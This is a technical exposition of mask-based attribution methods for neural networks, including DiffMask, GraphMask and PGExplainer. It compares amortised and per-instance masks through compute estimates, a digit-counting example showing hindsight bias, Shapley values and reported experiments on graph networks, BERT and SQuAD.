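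The two versions gave opposite results for the special markers that BERT adds at the start and end of a sentence. The markers were dispensable as inputs to the sentiment model but were the most important positions among its hidden states. The opening marker's importance is expected because the final classification step uses its hidden state. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the model uses the closing marker to gather information from the rest of the sentence. Removing 67.6% of the model's hidden states did not lower its F1.

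### GraphMask: a gate for every edge at every layer

GraphMask, the method of Schlichtkrull and colleagues, applies the same idea to graph neural networks. At layer k of such a network, each edge from node u to node v carries a message m, which the network computes from the states of both nodes and the type of the edge. Node v then combines its incoming messages into a new state. GraphMask places a gate on each message:

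z = g(hᵤ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, hᵥ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, m)

m̃ = z·m + (1 − z)·b⁽ᵏ⁾

The predictor g has one hidden layer and outputs the location parameter of a Hard Concrete gate. Its only inputs are the two node states and the message, which are all available when the network sends the message. It therefore uses no information from later layers or the final prediction.

Deleting most of a node's edges may make a network unstable if it was trained on graphs in which every node has many neighbours. Many edges then matter only because they keep the number of messages normal. Substituting a learned replacement b⁽ᵏ⁾ for the message avoids this problem by removing the content while keeping the number of messages the same.

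To explain a prediction, GraphMask runs the original network once and computes all the gates from that run. It then runs the network again with the gated messages. Masking in lower layers changes the node states in this second run, but the gates stay the same. In training, Schlichtkrull and colleagues added gates to the top layer first and worked downwards, training the existing gates briefly before adding gates to the next layer.

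Separate gates for each layer can show which layers use an edge, which a single mask over the whole graph cannot. Schlichtkrull and colleagues studied a three-layer network that answers questions by linking mentions of entities across documents. About 73.5% of its edges joined mentions with no other relation between them. These edges made up most of what GraphMask kept at the bottom layer, but it dropped all of them at the two layers above. Overall, it kept 27% of the edges, and accuracy fell by 0.4%.

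This network required a simpler predictor, which leaves out the message and combines the two node states using weights specific to the edge type. The network computes its updates by multiplying whole matrices, without forming individual messages. Forming a message for every possible pair of nodes would require computation that grows with the square of the number of nodes.

### What each predictor reads

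PGExplainer, which Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, also predicts a gate for each edge. It starts from the objective of GNNExplainer but sums it over many graphs or nodes and trains one network for all of them. The main difference from GraphMask is the input to that network. PGExplainer reads the node vectors eᵢ and eⱼ from the final layer of the model, after all the messages have been passed:

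explaining the label of a graph: γᵢⱼ = MLP([eᵢ; eⱼ])

explaining the label of node v: γᵢⱼ = MLP([eᵢ; eⱼ; eᵥ])

MLP is a small feed-forward network. The second version includes eᵥ because an edge may be important for the prediction at one node and irrelevant at another. PGExplainer uses the same mask at every layer. It uses the plain concrete distribution, so its gates never reach exactly 0, and users who want a subgraph select the top-ranked edges afterwards. Both designs remain in use. For example, *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) describes GraphMask and PGExplainer alongside GNNExplainer.

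Schulz and colleagues proposed the Readout Bottleneck as an amortised counterpart to their Per-Sample Bottleneck. Both use the same noise and information penalty, but in the Readout Bottleneck a second network predicts how much noise to add. The image classifier first runs without noise, and the second network collects feature maps from several depths and resizes them to match the layer under study. Three convolutional layers then combine the maps separately at each position and output the gates, and the classifier runs again with the noise added. Some of the maps come from layers above the one that receives the noise. Schlichtkrull and colleagues call such access to later computation look-ahead and designed GraphMask to avoid it.

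*VISION DIFFMASK* (Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues, 2023) adapts DiffMask to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as BERT processes words. Their 12-layer model has 14 classifiers. Two take the patch embeddings as input, one before and one after the model adds information about position, and the other 12 take the hidden states of the layers. Each classifier also takes the patch's embedding without position. Every mask combines the outputs of all 14 classifiers, so it uses information from every layer of the model. DiffMask does the same when ℓ is the last layer, but *VISION DIFFMASK* doesn't report how the mask changes from layer to layer.

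| Predictor | What it reads | What the gates act on | Replacement value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dabkowski and Gal | the image and the class to explain | pixels | blurred image, or random colour with noise |
| DiffMask | each word's embedding and its states up to layer ℓ | words | one learned vector |
| DiffMask for hidden states | the state at layer ℓ | states at layer ℓ | one learned vector per layer |
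| GraphMask | two node states and the message between them | messages at each layer | one learned vector per layer |
| PGExplainer | node vectors from the final layer | edges, equally at all layers | none; the edge is weakened |
| Readout Bottleneck | feature maps from several depths | activations at one layer | random noise |
| Vision DiffMask | each patch's embedding and its states at all layers | image patches | one learned vector |

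L2X, a 2018 method, also amortises feature selection, but De Cao and colleagues note that its selector is a separate model that does not read hidden states.

### When training pays for itself

Explaining an input with a trained DiffMask takes one run of the model, to obtain the hidden states, and a negligible amount of work for the classifiers. The cost lies in the training. With N training inputs and E epochs (complete passes over the training data), a researcher pays for E·N example passes before explaining anything. If a separate mask takes T passes, training becomes the cheaper option after about

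E·N / T explained inputs

The sentiment version of DiffMask trained for 100 epochs on 8,544 sentences, or 854,400 example passes. Suppose T is 500, the number of steps De Cao and colleagues used for the per-instance methods in their toy task. Training the mask predictor then takes less computation than optimising a separate mask for each sentence once there are more than about 1,700 sentences to explain. This estimate is rough because the toy model was far smaller than BERT, and a separate mask for BERT might need more or fewer steps. The table repeats the calculation for other settings.

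| Predictor | Example passes in training | Passes per separate mask | Inputs needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMask, sentiment | 100 × 8,544 = 854,400 | 500 | about 1,700 |
| DiffMask, sentiment | 100 × 8,544 = 854,400 | 100 | about 8,500 |
| DiffMask, hidden states in question answering | 4 × 86,706 = 346,824 | 500 | about 700 |
| Readout Bottleneck | 20 × 1.28 million = 25.6 million | 100 | about 256,000 |

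The 100-pass figure is for the Per-Sample Bottleneck, a fast per-instance method. A mask predictor has to explain many inputs before it uses less computation than such a method. Even at 500 steps per mask, optimising a separate mask for each of the 1,101 sentences in the sentiment validation set would take about 550,000 passes, fewer than the training run. Amortisation saves computation when a system must explain a steady stream of inputs. It also helps when an answer has to come immediately, as in the video applications Dabkowski and Gal had in mind.

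The calculation also treats all passes as equal, which slightly favours amortisation. A per-instance run processes the original input once and then only masked versions, whereas each training pass for DiffMask or GraphMask runs the model on both the original and the masked input. Schlichtkrull and colleagues say that a GraphMask iteration takes at most twice as much computation as an iteration of training the original model. If a backward pass takes at least as much computation as a forward pass, the extra run raises the break-even point by at most half, from about 1,700 sentences to about 2,600.

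Failed runs add to the total training time. Nalmpantis and colleagues had to search extensively for settings under which Vision DiffMask would train, and even with the best settings, training diverged from some random starts. The first few epochs were critical because, if the initial masks hid too much of the image, the output divergence stayed high whatever the gate values were. The optimiser could then lower its loss only by reducing λ towards 0, after which nothing prevented it from masking the whole image. They therefore initialised the predictor to mask about 30% of each image. A successful run took 10 hours on one graphics card for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. A single epoch on ImageNet took 18 hours, even though training began from the predictor already trained on CIFAR-10.

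Phang and colleagues found that a mask predictor can learn from much less data than the full training set. With only 10 images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, its localisation error was 38.5%, compared with 35.8% for their fully trained predictor. They concluded that training could be a lightweight procedure, but they reduced computation by less than they reduced data. The predictor was still allowed as many updates as one epoch over the full training set, compared with 12 epochs for the full version. It was also trained against a changing pool of classifiers, and Phang and colleagues caution that such a predictor identifies regions useful to image classifiers in general and may be inadequate for interpreting a specific one.

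A mask predictor has to be retrained for each model it explains, whereas a per-instance method can be used on a new model immediately. Sarpong and Commey point out that the predictor is also an additional model whose validity has to be verified.

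## Why a mask fitted to one input tends towards erasure

A mask optimised for one input often leaves out features that the model used, even when the optimiser works perfectly. The reason is easiest to see in a simple task, where we can work out which features a model must use.

A model might read a sequence of digits and decide whether it contains more 8s than 1s. The sequence 8 8 3 1 8 1 5 has three 8s and two 1s, so the answer is yes. De Cao and colleagues tested attribution methods on a task of this kind, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues used a version in which a graph network compares the numbers of edges of two colours.

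One way to solve the task is to keep a tally, adding 1 for each digit 8 and subtracting 1 for each digit 1, and to answer yes if the final tally is above 0. Here the replacement value b is a blank that leaves the tally unchanged. The table shows the tally for the full sequence and for a masked sequence that keeps only the first occurrence of 8.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
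| Full sequence | 8 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Tally | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Masked sequence | 8 | *b* | *b* | *b* | *b* | *b* | *b* |
| Tally | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both runs end at 1 and give the answer yes, but five digits moved the tally on the full sequence and only one did on the masked sequence.

A trained network may not store its counts in this form, but it has to count somehow. The network that De Cao and colleagues trained answered more than 99% of the test sequences correctly, which they say it could not have done without counting both digits. Schlichtkrull and colleagues reason in the same way and define the correct explanation as all the edges of the two counted colours and no others. By that standard, the correct mask for the digits keeps only the three 8s and the two 1s. The model also has to read the 3 and the 5 to rule them out, but it does not use them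 after that.

The smallest mask keeps a single 8. Its precision, the share of kept digits that the model used, is 100%. Its recall, the share of used digits that the mask keeps, is 20%, because it keeps one of the five digits the model used. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 33%.

The result is worse when the answer is no. In 8 1 3 1, the tally ends at −1. Blanking every digit gives a tally of 0, which isn't above 0 either, so the answer stays no. The smallest mask that preserves the answer is therefore empty for every sequence whose answer is no.

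### Hindsight bias

Concluding from the single 8 that the model ignored the other digits would be hindsight bias, because the mask is safe to use only if you already know the model's answer. For 8 1 1, the model's answer is no, but keeping the first 8 and blanking everything else still gives yes.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues describe the same problem as a form of overfitting. Because the mask is fitted to only one example, the search removes edges that the model needed whenever a smaller subgraph can produce a similar prediction. Unlike ordinary overfitting, this does not come from noise in the data. A better optimiser would not fix it either, because the single 8 is the true optimum of the objective.

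De Cao and colleagues found a similar result on a question-answering model. They asked the model where the Broncos had practised for the Super Bowl and gave it a passage that named Stanford University. Erasure search kept little more than the answer and discarded even the question. A model that receives only "Stanford University" has nothing else to choose as its answer, so its prediction doesn't change. But if a model ignored the question on the full input, it would give the same answer to every question about the passage.

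### The argument step by step

The case against per-instance masks has five steps:

1. The objective favours the fewest features that keep the output within the tolerance.
2. On a single input, fewer features than the model used can be enough for the same output.
3. Each gate has its own free parameter, so the optimiser can choose any set of features.
4. The best mask for that input is therefore the one that erasure search would return.
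5. The model may have used some of the removed features, so the mask understates what it used.

Knowing how many digits the model used is not enough to identify them. Extremal perturbations avoid favouring small masks by fixing the size of the mask and maximising the class score. Suppose a researcher correctly guesses that the model used five digits. The five-digit mask with the highest tally keeps the three 8s, the 3 and the 5, because including a 1 would lower the tally. Its precision and recall are both 60%. Requiring the mask to match the original tally of 1 does not identify the right digits either. Seven sets of five digits have that tally, and only one of them contains both 1s. The other six each consist of two 8s, one 1, the 3 and the 5.

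With free gate parameters, the optimiser can choose any of the 2⁷ = 128 masks for seven digits. Smoothness penalties and coarse grids exclude some masks in image methods, and gradient descent can miss the optimum. But missing the optimum does not bring back the 1s. If a run ends with one 8 and one unnecessary digit, that digit can be the 3, which leaves the answer unchanged, but not a 1, because one 8 and one 1 tie and change the answer to no. A mask predictor differs because it cannot set the gates for one input without affecting those for others.

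The last step depends on what "used" means. The model did take the two 1s into account, even though blanking both leaves the answer at yes. Replacing the 3 with another 1 gives three 8s and three 1s, and the answer becomes no. If the two original 1s are blank, the same replacement gives three 8s and one 1, and the answer stays yes. The effect of the new digit therefore depends on the 1s that were already there. They made no difference to the answer on this input only because the 8s outnumbered them.

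### When a smaller set can match the output

How much a mask can leave out depends on how much the output reveals about the counts. The table gives the smallest masks that exactly reproduce the output for four models with different outputs.

| What the output depends on | Three 8s and two 1s | Four 8s and two 1s |
|---|---|---|
| whether 8s outnumber 1s | one 8 | one 8 |
| the number of 8s minus the number of 1s | one 8 | two 8s |
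| the share of 8s among the 8s and 1s | all five digits | two 8s and one 1 |
| both counts separately | all five digits | all six digits |

A classifier usually outputs a probability rather than a yes or no, and the objective compares these probabilities. If the probability depends on the number of 8s minus the number of 1s, and there are more 8s, the optimal mask keeps only as many 8s as that difference and still no 1s. If there are more 1s, it keeps only 1s, and a tie again gives an empty mask.

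A stricter tolerance does not help. Suppose the probability of yes is σ(tally). The original sequence and a single 8 both give 0.73, so a mask that keeps only one 8 has zero divergence and passes any tolerance. A mask that keeps all three 8s but drops the 1s that opposed them has a tally of 3 and a probability of 0.95, which is too confident. Its divergence is about 0.27, so a tolerance of 0.05 rules it out, even though it includes more of the digits that the model used.

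When three of five counted digits are 8s, a model that outputs the share of 8s escapes the problem only if the output must match exactly, since no smaller set of those digits has the same share. If the model outputs the share as its probability, the original output is 0.6. Keeping only one 8 and one 1 gives 0.5, a divergence of only 0.02, so a tolerance of 0.05 would allow the other three counted digits to be removed.

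Hindsight bias varies with the model and the input, and is worst when the evidence is redundant or when some of it counts against the prediction. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) proposes a method that looks for sufficient input subsets, which are minimal sets of features that keep a score above a threshold when a mask hides everything else. The paper considers a model that scores several separate groups of features and outputs the lowest score. If every group needs all its features to reach the threshold, the method returns all the groups together, and the mask contains everything the model used. If the model outputs the highest score instead, any one group is enough, although the model still had to score the others to find the highest.

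A stricter requirement on the mask can change which mask is optimal. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's parameters, not its inputs, into components. It requires every subset that includes the important components to be sufficient, so any combination of the unimportant ones can be removed without harm. In the digits example, this requirement rules out the single 8, because restoring both 1s without the other 8s changes the answer to no. If only the yes/no answer matters, the smallest set that passes is the three 8s. If the output has to match the tally, the smallest set is all five counted digits, because restoring any missing 8 or 1 would change the tally. Recovering the correct mask here requires both the richer output and the stricter requirement.

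### Many masks with an equal claim

Any one of the three 8s is enough for the model to answer yes. The objective gives all three one-digit masks the same value, so the random draws of the gates or small differences in the model's response determine which 8 remains. Two runs on the same input can return masks with no digit in common, and both can be optimal. If the input has four 8s and two 1s and the output has to match the tally, six pairs of 8s are optimal.

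Work on formal explanation, which seeks explanations with mathematical guarantees, also recognises this problem. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) notes that one input may have several distinct minimal explanations. *FAME* (2026) distinguishes a minimal explanation, which stops working if any one feature is removed, from a minimum explanation, which has the fewest features. In an example with three features, the first is enough alone, while the second and third are enough only together. That pair is minimal but not minimum. An optimiser that removes features one at a time can stop at such a pair and never find the single feature.

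Combining all the minimal masks avoids an arbitrary choice among them, but in the counting example it still leaves out both 1s. The combination contains the three 8s, which raises recall to 60% and F1 to 75%. No minimal mask can include a 1, because any set that gives the answer yes still does so when a 1 is removed. Repeating the optimisation from many random starts would therefore leave out the 1s too.

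Carter and colleagues do something similar when they collect several subsets for one input. Their method finds one subset, hides it and searches the remaining features for another. It finds each subset by repeatedly hiding the feature whose removal leaves the highest score. If the score is the tally, it hides the 1s first, since removing them raises the tally, and the last digit left is an 8. Hiding that 8 in the original sequence leaves two 8s and two 1s, so the answer becomes no. The method continues only while the remaining features together support the decision, so it stops there. The collection contains one 8, even though either of the other two would also be enough alone.

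The deletion game does not solve the problem either. Removing one 8 from the original sequence makes a tie, so the smallest set whose removal changes the answer is again a single 8. For 8 1 3 1, the answer changes from no to yes only when both 1s are removed. Deletion therefore selects the 1s where preservation gives an empty mask, but it omits the 8. It never selects 8s and 1s together, because removing an 8 and removing a 1 move the tally in opposite directions.

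### Shapley values on the same example

*Explaining by Removing* describes removal-based methods by three independent choices: how to remove features, which output to examine, and how to summarise the effects. A researcher can therefore change one and keep the others. To test whether removal itself causes the loss of the 1s, a researcher could keep the blanks and the yes/no output and replace the search for a smallest set with Shapley values.

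A feature's Shapley value is the average change it makes to the answer when features are added to a blank input in random order. Here, yes counts as 1 and no as 0. The 3 and the 5 never change the answer, so their Shapley values are 0 and only the order of the five counted digits matters.

An 8 changes the answer from no to yes if the digits before it contain equally many 8s and 1s. It is equally likely to come first, second, third, fourth or fifth:

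- If it comes first, there is nothing before it, so the counts are equal.
- If it comes third, four of the six possible pairs before it consist of one 8 and one 1.
- If it comes fifth, the other two 8s and both 1s are before it, so the counts are equal.
- If it comes second or fourth, an odd number of digits comes before it, so the counts cannot be equal.

Its value is therefore

(1 + 4/6 + 1) / 5 = 8/15 ≈ 0.533

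A 1 changes the answer from yes to no if the 8s before it outnumber the 1s by exactly one. This happens in three of the four cases when it comes second, in three of the four when it comes fourth, and never otherwise:

−(3/4 + 3/4) / 5 = −0.3

The five values add up to 3 × 0.533 − 2 × 0.3 = 1, the change from "no" on the blank input to "yes" on the full one. Every digit that the model counted has a nonzero value, and the sign shows whether the digit moved the answer towards "yes" or "no".

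For the input 8 1 3 1, where the smallest mask is empty, the 8 has a value of 1/3 and each 1 has a value of −1/6. These values add up to 0 because the blank and full inputs give the same answer, but they still show that the 8 and the 1s affected the answer in opposite ways. The problem with the smallest mask is therefore the search for a minimum, not the removal of features itself.

Methods that do not search for a smallest set can also miss digits that the model counted. On the original sequence, leave-one-out gives each 8 a score of 1 and each 1 a score of 0. In a sequence with 1s and no 8s, no subset gives the answer yes, so every digit has a Shapley value of 0 even though the model counted the 1s. Using the tally as the output would fix this case, since each 1 would then have a Shapley value of −1.

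### What is enough and what was used

So far, a mask that omits the 1s has counted as an error. But several methods are designed to find which features are enough for the decision. For these methods, omitting the 1s is not an error, and a single 8 can be the right answer.

*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) groups such methods by how they treat the features outside the chosen set. A method may replace these features with fixed values, draw their values at random, or require the prediction to hold for all the values they could take within some range. The table applies these conditions to 8 8 3 1 8 1 5.

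| What happens to the other digits | Smallest set that is enough for yes |
|---|---|
| they become blank | one 8 |
| they become random digits, and the answer must be yes at least 95% of the time | three digits, such as the three 8s |
| they may become any digits at all | the three 8s, the 3 and the 5 |

In the middle row, each of the other digits is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the answer is yes in about 70% of cases with one 8 fixed, 94% with two and 99.7% with three. In the last row, the 3 and the 5 belong to the set because they could otherwise become 1s and outvote the 8s. The two actual 1s do not belong to it because they already have the worst possible value. The strictest kind of sufficient set is therefore correct as a guarantee, but it would be wrong as an account of what the model used, since it includes two digits that did not count and omits two that did.

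Guarantees of this kind are useful where a single exception could be dangerous, and Bassan and colleagues cite safety-critical systems as the case where strict sufficiency matters. Such guarantees are hard to establish because, according to *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), even checking whether a given set is sufficient for a neural network is NP-complete, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. The paper proposes merging neurons that behave similarly and searching on the smaller network, which is built so that any set sufficient there is also sufficient for the original. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-complete even when the other features take fixed replacement values. They avoid this search by training a classifier to output a sufficient set along with each prediction, but this method cannot explain a model that is already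 trained.

Sufficient conditions also help people predict what a model will do on new inputs. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) look for a rule that keeps the prediction the same with high probability when the rest of the input varies. For one sentiment model, the presence of "not" and "bad" almost guaranteed a positive label. If several rules qualify, they choose the one that applies to the most inputs, a criterion that a count of features alone does not provide.

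Ribeiro and colleagues tested these rules with 26 students who had some training in machine learning. The students predicted a model's answers to new questions about an image, and could decline when they were unsure. After seeing one rule, they got 93.0% of their predictions right, compared with 57.5% after an explanation that gave each feature a weight and 61.5% with no explanation. They made predictions for only 31.9% of the questions after seeing a rule, compared with 71.5% after seeing the weights. The rules seem to have helped them recognise when they did not know the answer. The experiment is good evidence that sufficient conditions help with prediction, but it did not test whether those conditions identify what the model used.

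A small sufficient set can also expose a defect in a model. In another example from Ribeiro and colleagues, the word "What" was enough to make a model answer "dog" to questions about a photograph, including a nonsensical one about a toenail in a flowchart. Carter and colleagues found that the word "delicious" alone could make one of their models predict a high rating for a beer's aroma. They also compared two kinds of model by swapping the subsets found for each, and a subset that was enough for one was typically not enough for the other. These findings are about what can trigger a prediction, so they hold even though other words may have contributed to the original prediction.

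Carter and colleagues make a stronger claim, that their subsets point to "the relevant information it uses to arrive at a decision". The counting example shows that this is not true in general, and their own analysis explains why. They show that when a model's score rises with a weighted sum of the features, no subset includes a feature that lowers the score. The tally is such a sum, and the 1s lower the score for yes. Their method also returns nothing when the fully masked input already receives the decision, which covers every no in the counting task. They defend this by arguing that it is hard to say which part of an input is responsible for a decision the model reaches by default. That is reasonable if the question is which features were enough for the decision, but the model still had to count the digits to answer no.

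The difference matters most when someone wants to show that a model did *not* use a feature. Suppose an auditor needs to know whether a lending model uses an applicant's postcode, and the smallest mask for a refusal keeps only the applicant's low income. The postcode may have counted in the applicant's favour, like the 1s in the counting example, or may have been a second reason for refusal. The auditor can't tell from the mask whether either of these happened or the model ignored the postcode. If the smallest mask includes the postcode, removing it from the masked input would change the output beyond the tolerance, so the auditor learns that the model responds to postcodes, at least on that masked input.

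## Experiments that compare the two approaches

DiffMask and GraphMask allow a direct comparison because each also has a non-amortised version, which fits the same kind of gates to one example at a time. GraphMask's three developers also worked on DiffMask and ran most of the comparisons, so the two sets of results don't come from independent groups.

### Counting coloured edges

Schlichtkrull and colleagues trained a one-layer graph network on star-shaped graphs, in which 6 to 12 outer nodes each connect to the centre by a coloured edge. A query names two colours, x and y, and the network predicts whether the x edges outnumber the y edges. The trained network classified every example correctly. The correct mask keeps exactly the x and y edges.

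| Method | How it explains an input | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure search | separate search | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer | separate mask | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask, non-amortised | separate mask | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| GraphMask, amortised | trained predictor | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| Information bottleneck | trained predictor | 55.3 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
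| Integrated gradients | gradients, no mask | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |

Erasure search had a recall of 16.7%, meaning it kept one in six of the edges the network had counted. It could drop the others because one x edge is enough to produce the answer yes, just as a single 8 was enough in the digits example. GNNExplainer, which uses soft gates, reached almost the same result.

For every 100 counted edges, non-amortised GraphMask kept about 26, plus one edge of another colour, while erasure search kept 17. Most of the additional edges were probably x edges, since these support the answer yes and y edges oppose it. A single x edge may also have left the network less confident than it was on the full graph, so that GraphMask had to keep a second one to stay within the tolerance.

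The two GraphMask rows give the cleanest evidence for amortisation, because both use the same network, gates and objective. Amortisation raises recall from 26.2% to 100% with almost no change in precision. But the information bottleneck also uses a trained predictor and scores low, so a trained predictor is not enough on its own.

This task is also unusually favourable to a shared predictor. Every node starts with the same vector, which encodes only the query, and a message depends only on that vector and the edge's colour. Two edges of the same colour in one graph therefore carry identical messages between nodes with identical states. These messages and states are the only inputs to GraphMask's predictor, so it has to give both edges the same gate parameter and cannot single out one x edge to keep. It only has to learn which colours to keep. It has to keep both, because keeping only the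 x edges would change the answer to yes in graphs where the y edges are in the majority. In most real graphs, edges of the same type carry different messages, and a predictor could learn to separate them.

### Integrated gradients on the same task

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, needs neither a trained predictor nor a search. It moves all the features together from their replacement values to their original values and averages the gradients along the way. For edges, this means opening all the gates together from 0 to 1:

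score of edge i = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂zᵢ dα, with every gate set to α

The digits example shows why this method does well at counting. Suppose again that the probability of yes is σ(tally). For 8 8 3 1 8 1 5, the tally with every gate at α is 3α − 2α = α. Each 8 then scores σ(1) − σ(0) ≈ 0.23, each 1 scores −0.23, and the 3 and the 5 score 0. All five counted digits receive scores of equal magnitude because the method does not favour a small set. Amortisation is therefore not the only way to recover the counted features. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that a method which minimises mask size can do much better with a shared predictor than with separate masks.

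Integrated gradients still lost some accuracy when Schlichtkrull and colleagues converted its scores into a mask. For integrated gradients, GNNExplainer and the information bottleneck, they kept the edges that scored above a cut-off, and chose whichever of nine cut-offs gave the highest F1 on validation data. A badly chosen cut-off is therefore unlikely to explain GNNExplainer's low recall. But no single cut-off suited integrated gradients, because its scores varied greatly between graphs with different numbers of edges. The same happens with digits. In a sequence with four 8s and one 1, each counted digit scores about 0.15 in absolute value instead of 0.23. A measure that ranked the edges within each graph might have given integrated gradients a higher score.

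### Counting digits

In the digit task of De Cao and colleagues, each input is a sequence of up to ten digits and a query of two digits to compare. Each position in the sequence has a 50% chance of holding one of the two queried digits. The network combines each digit with the query in a feed-forward layer, then passes the results to a recurrent layer that processes them in order.

They gave the feed-forward layer only two output values per digit so they could plot its hidden states. In the plot, a straight line separated the states of queried digits from the others. They concluded that the feed-forward layer marks which digits matter and the recurrent layer counts them. The correct attribution therefore gives equal weight to the hidden state of every queried digit and none to the rest.

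They scored each method by its Jensen–Shannon divergence from this correct attribution, after scaling the attributions to sum to 1. If p is the correct attribution, q is the method's attribution and r is their average, the divergence is

JS(p, q) = ½·KL(p ‖ r) + ½·KL(q ‖ r)

It is 0 for identical attributions and at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

| Method | Average divergence from the correct attribution |
|---|---|
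| Exact erasure search | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.27 |
| Guan and others' noise method (2019) | 0.24 |
| Information bottleneck | 0.18 |
| DiffMask, amortised | 0.00 |

For our sequence with five counted digits, a mask that keeps only one 8 has a divergence of 0.42. It would be 0.32 with three counted digits and 0.22 with two, so an average of 0.27 is about what one-digit masks should score on sequences this short.

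The table has no row for non-amortised DiffMask. Of the two tasks, only the coloured-edge task compares amortised and non-amortised versions of the same method. Amortised DiffMask differs from exact erasure search in its random gates, learned replacement value and shared predictor, so the fall from 0.27 to 0.00 cannot be credited to amortisation alone. Like erasure search, the two noise methods in the table optimised a separate explanation for each sequence, but both came closer to the correct attribution.

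Integrated gradients did as badly as erasure search here, although it did well on coloured edges. The difference may be partly due to the measures. F1 depends only on which features pass the cut-off, whereas the divergence also penalises unequal weights. Suppose a method gives one counted digit a weight of 0.6 and the other four 0.1 each. With a cut-off of 0.05, its F1 is perfect, but its divergence is 0.09. The networks also differ, and a recurrent layer may respond to a digit differently depending on its position in the sequence.

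In this task, DiffMask's input masks depend on which layer is available to its classifiers. With only the embeddings available, DiffMask kept every digit, because a classifier given a digit without the query cannot determine whether that digit will count. Once the output of the feed-forward layer was available, DiffMask kept only the queried digits. De Cao and colleagues report the same pattern across the whole test set.

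For the sequence 8 8 3 1 8 1 5, the mask from the embedding layer includes the 3 and the 5, so its precision is 71%. De Cao and colleagues interpret the mask as showing what the model can already rule out at that depth. It is correct on that reading, but it includes too much as an account of which digits the model counted. A trained predictor can therefore keep a feature only because it lacks the information to discard it, and a larger mask is not always more faithful.

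### Per-instance masks against exact erasure search

The argument that per-instance masks omit features the model uses assumes that gradient descent ends up near the result of erasure search. De Cao and colleagues' test on the small sentiment classifier checks this assumption on real text. About a third of the per-instance masks were optimal. Overall, the per-instance masks had a precision of 81.26%, a recall of 85.89% and an F1 of 80.75 against an optimal mask, and they kept about 31% of the words.

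These scores measure agreement with erasure search, whereas those for the coloured edges measure agreement with the features the network used. If erasure search is wrong, a high F1 means that the per-instance masks reproduce its errors. The scores do not show that the words left out influenced the classifier, because nobody knows the correct attribution for these sentences. The comparison also does not include amortised masks, and the optimiser might miss the erasure-search solution more often on longer sentences.

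### The answer span in question answering

The passage about the Broncos comes from SQuAD, a dataset of questions whose answers are spans of an accompanying passage. De Cao and colleagues explained the predictions of a 24-layer BERT. Non-amortised DiffMask, like erasure search, kept little except the answer.

Averaged over the layers, amortised DiffMask instead kept the words of the question, the verb "practice" in both sentences of the passage, and all the named places that could have been the answer. In the later layers, the question and the correct answer were the most important. This result is more believable, since the model has to read the question.

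De Cao and colleagues compare the two kinds of mask qualitatively on a few examples, which does not show how often they differ. They report figures for the whole dataset only for the amortised version. Even where DiffMask removed more than 95% of the tokens, the model kept its original prediction more than 90% of the time, so amortisation does not prevent very small masks.

When the model answered wrongly, DiffMask kept the tokens of the correct answer about 60% of the time. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the model still treated that answer as a candidate. A search fitted to the single input would probably drop those tokens, since the wrong answer's span can be enough to reproduce the prediction. But DiffMask might also have kept them because its classifiers could not predict which candidate the model would choose. SQuAD has no known correct attributions that could show which explanation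 is right.

### The layers of a WikiHop network

The comparison on the WikiHop dataset is more systematic. Schlichtkrull and colleagues took the three-layer graph network that links mentions of entities across documents and measured how much of each explanation falls in each layer. They then compared these shares with the network's accuracy after dropping all the edges in one layer. The table gives percentages, and the middle figure for non-amortised GraphMask is 100 minus the other two.

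| | Bottom layer | Middle layer | Top layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphMask, amortised | 51.6 | 28.8 | 19.6 |
| GraphMask, non-amortised | 0.4 | 8.6 | 91.0 |
| GNNExplainer | 4.3 | 11.9 | 83.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.3 | 33.0 | 55.7 |
| Accuracy without this layer's edges (59.0 with all edges) | 33.1 | 41.6 | 52.0 |

Dropping the bottom layer lowered accuracy by 25.9 percentage points, the middle by 17.4 and the top by 7.0. Amortised GraphMask is the only method in the table that ranks the layers in this order. Both methods that fit a separate mask for each instance rank them in the opposite order.

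Schlichtkrull and colleagues inspected GNNExplainer's masks, which often kept only top-layer edges leading to the predicted answer. A few such edges were enough to reproduce the prediction, much as the answer span was enough in SQuAD. Amortised GraphMask also kept evidence about other candidates. In its masks, a path connected the predicted answer to an entity from the query in 72.1% of cases, compared with 69.2% for the average candidate. If the network compares candidates, an explanation should include the evidence for the rejected ones, just as the correct mask for the digits includes the 1s.

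The accuracy test is weaker evidence than it appears from the matching order, because dropping a layer is itself a form of erasure. The network then has to run on graphs unlike those it was trained on, and any disruption in the bottom layer also affects the two layers above it.

Another result from the same paper gives reason for this concern. Schlichtkrull and colleagues gradually removed, at random, the edges that GraphMask had retained in the three layers. Accuracy fell from 58.6% with all the retained edges to 55.2% with three quarters of them, 52.8% with half, 47.7% with a quarter and 45.2% with none. The network was more accurate with every edge masked in every layer (45.2%) than with edges dropped only from the bottom layer (33.1%).

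The paper does not explain the discrepancy. It may arise because GraphMask replaces each masked edge with a learned message, while the layer test removed the edges outright and so changed the number of messages each node received. If so, about 12 of the 25.9 points lost without the bottom layer would be due to how the edges were removed, not the information they carried. Replacing one layer's messages at a time with the learned ones would be a fairer test, but Schlichtkrull and colleagues don't report it.

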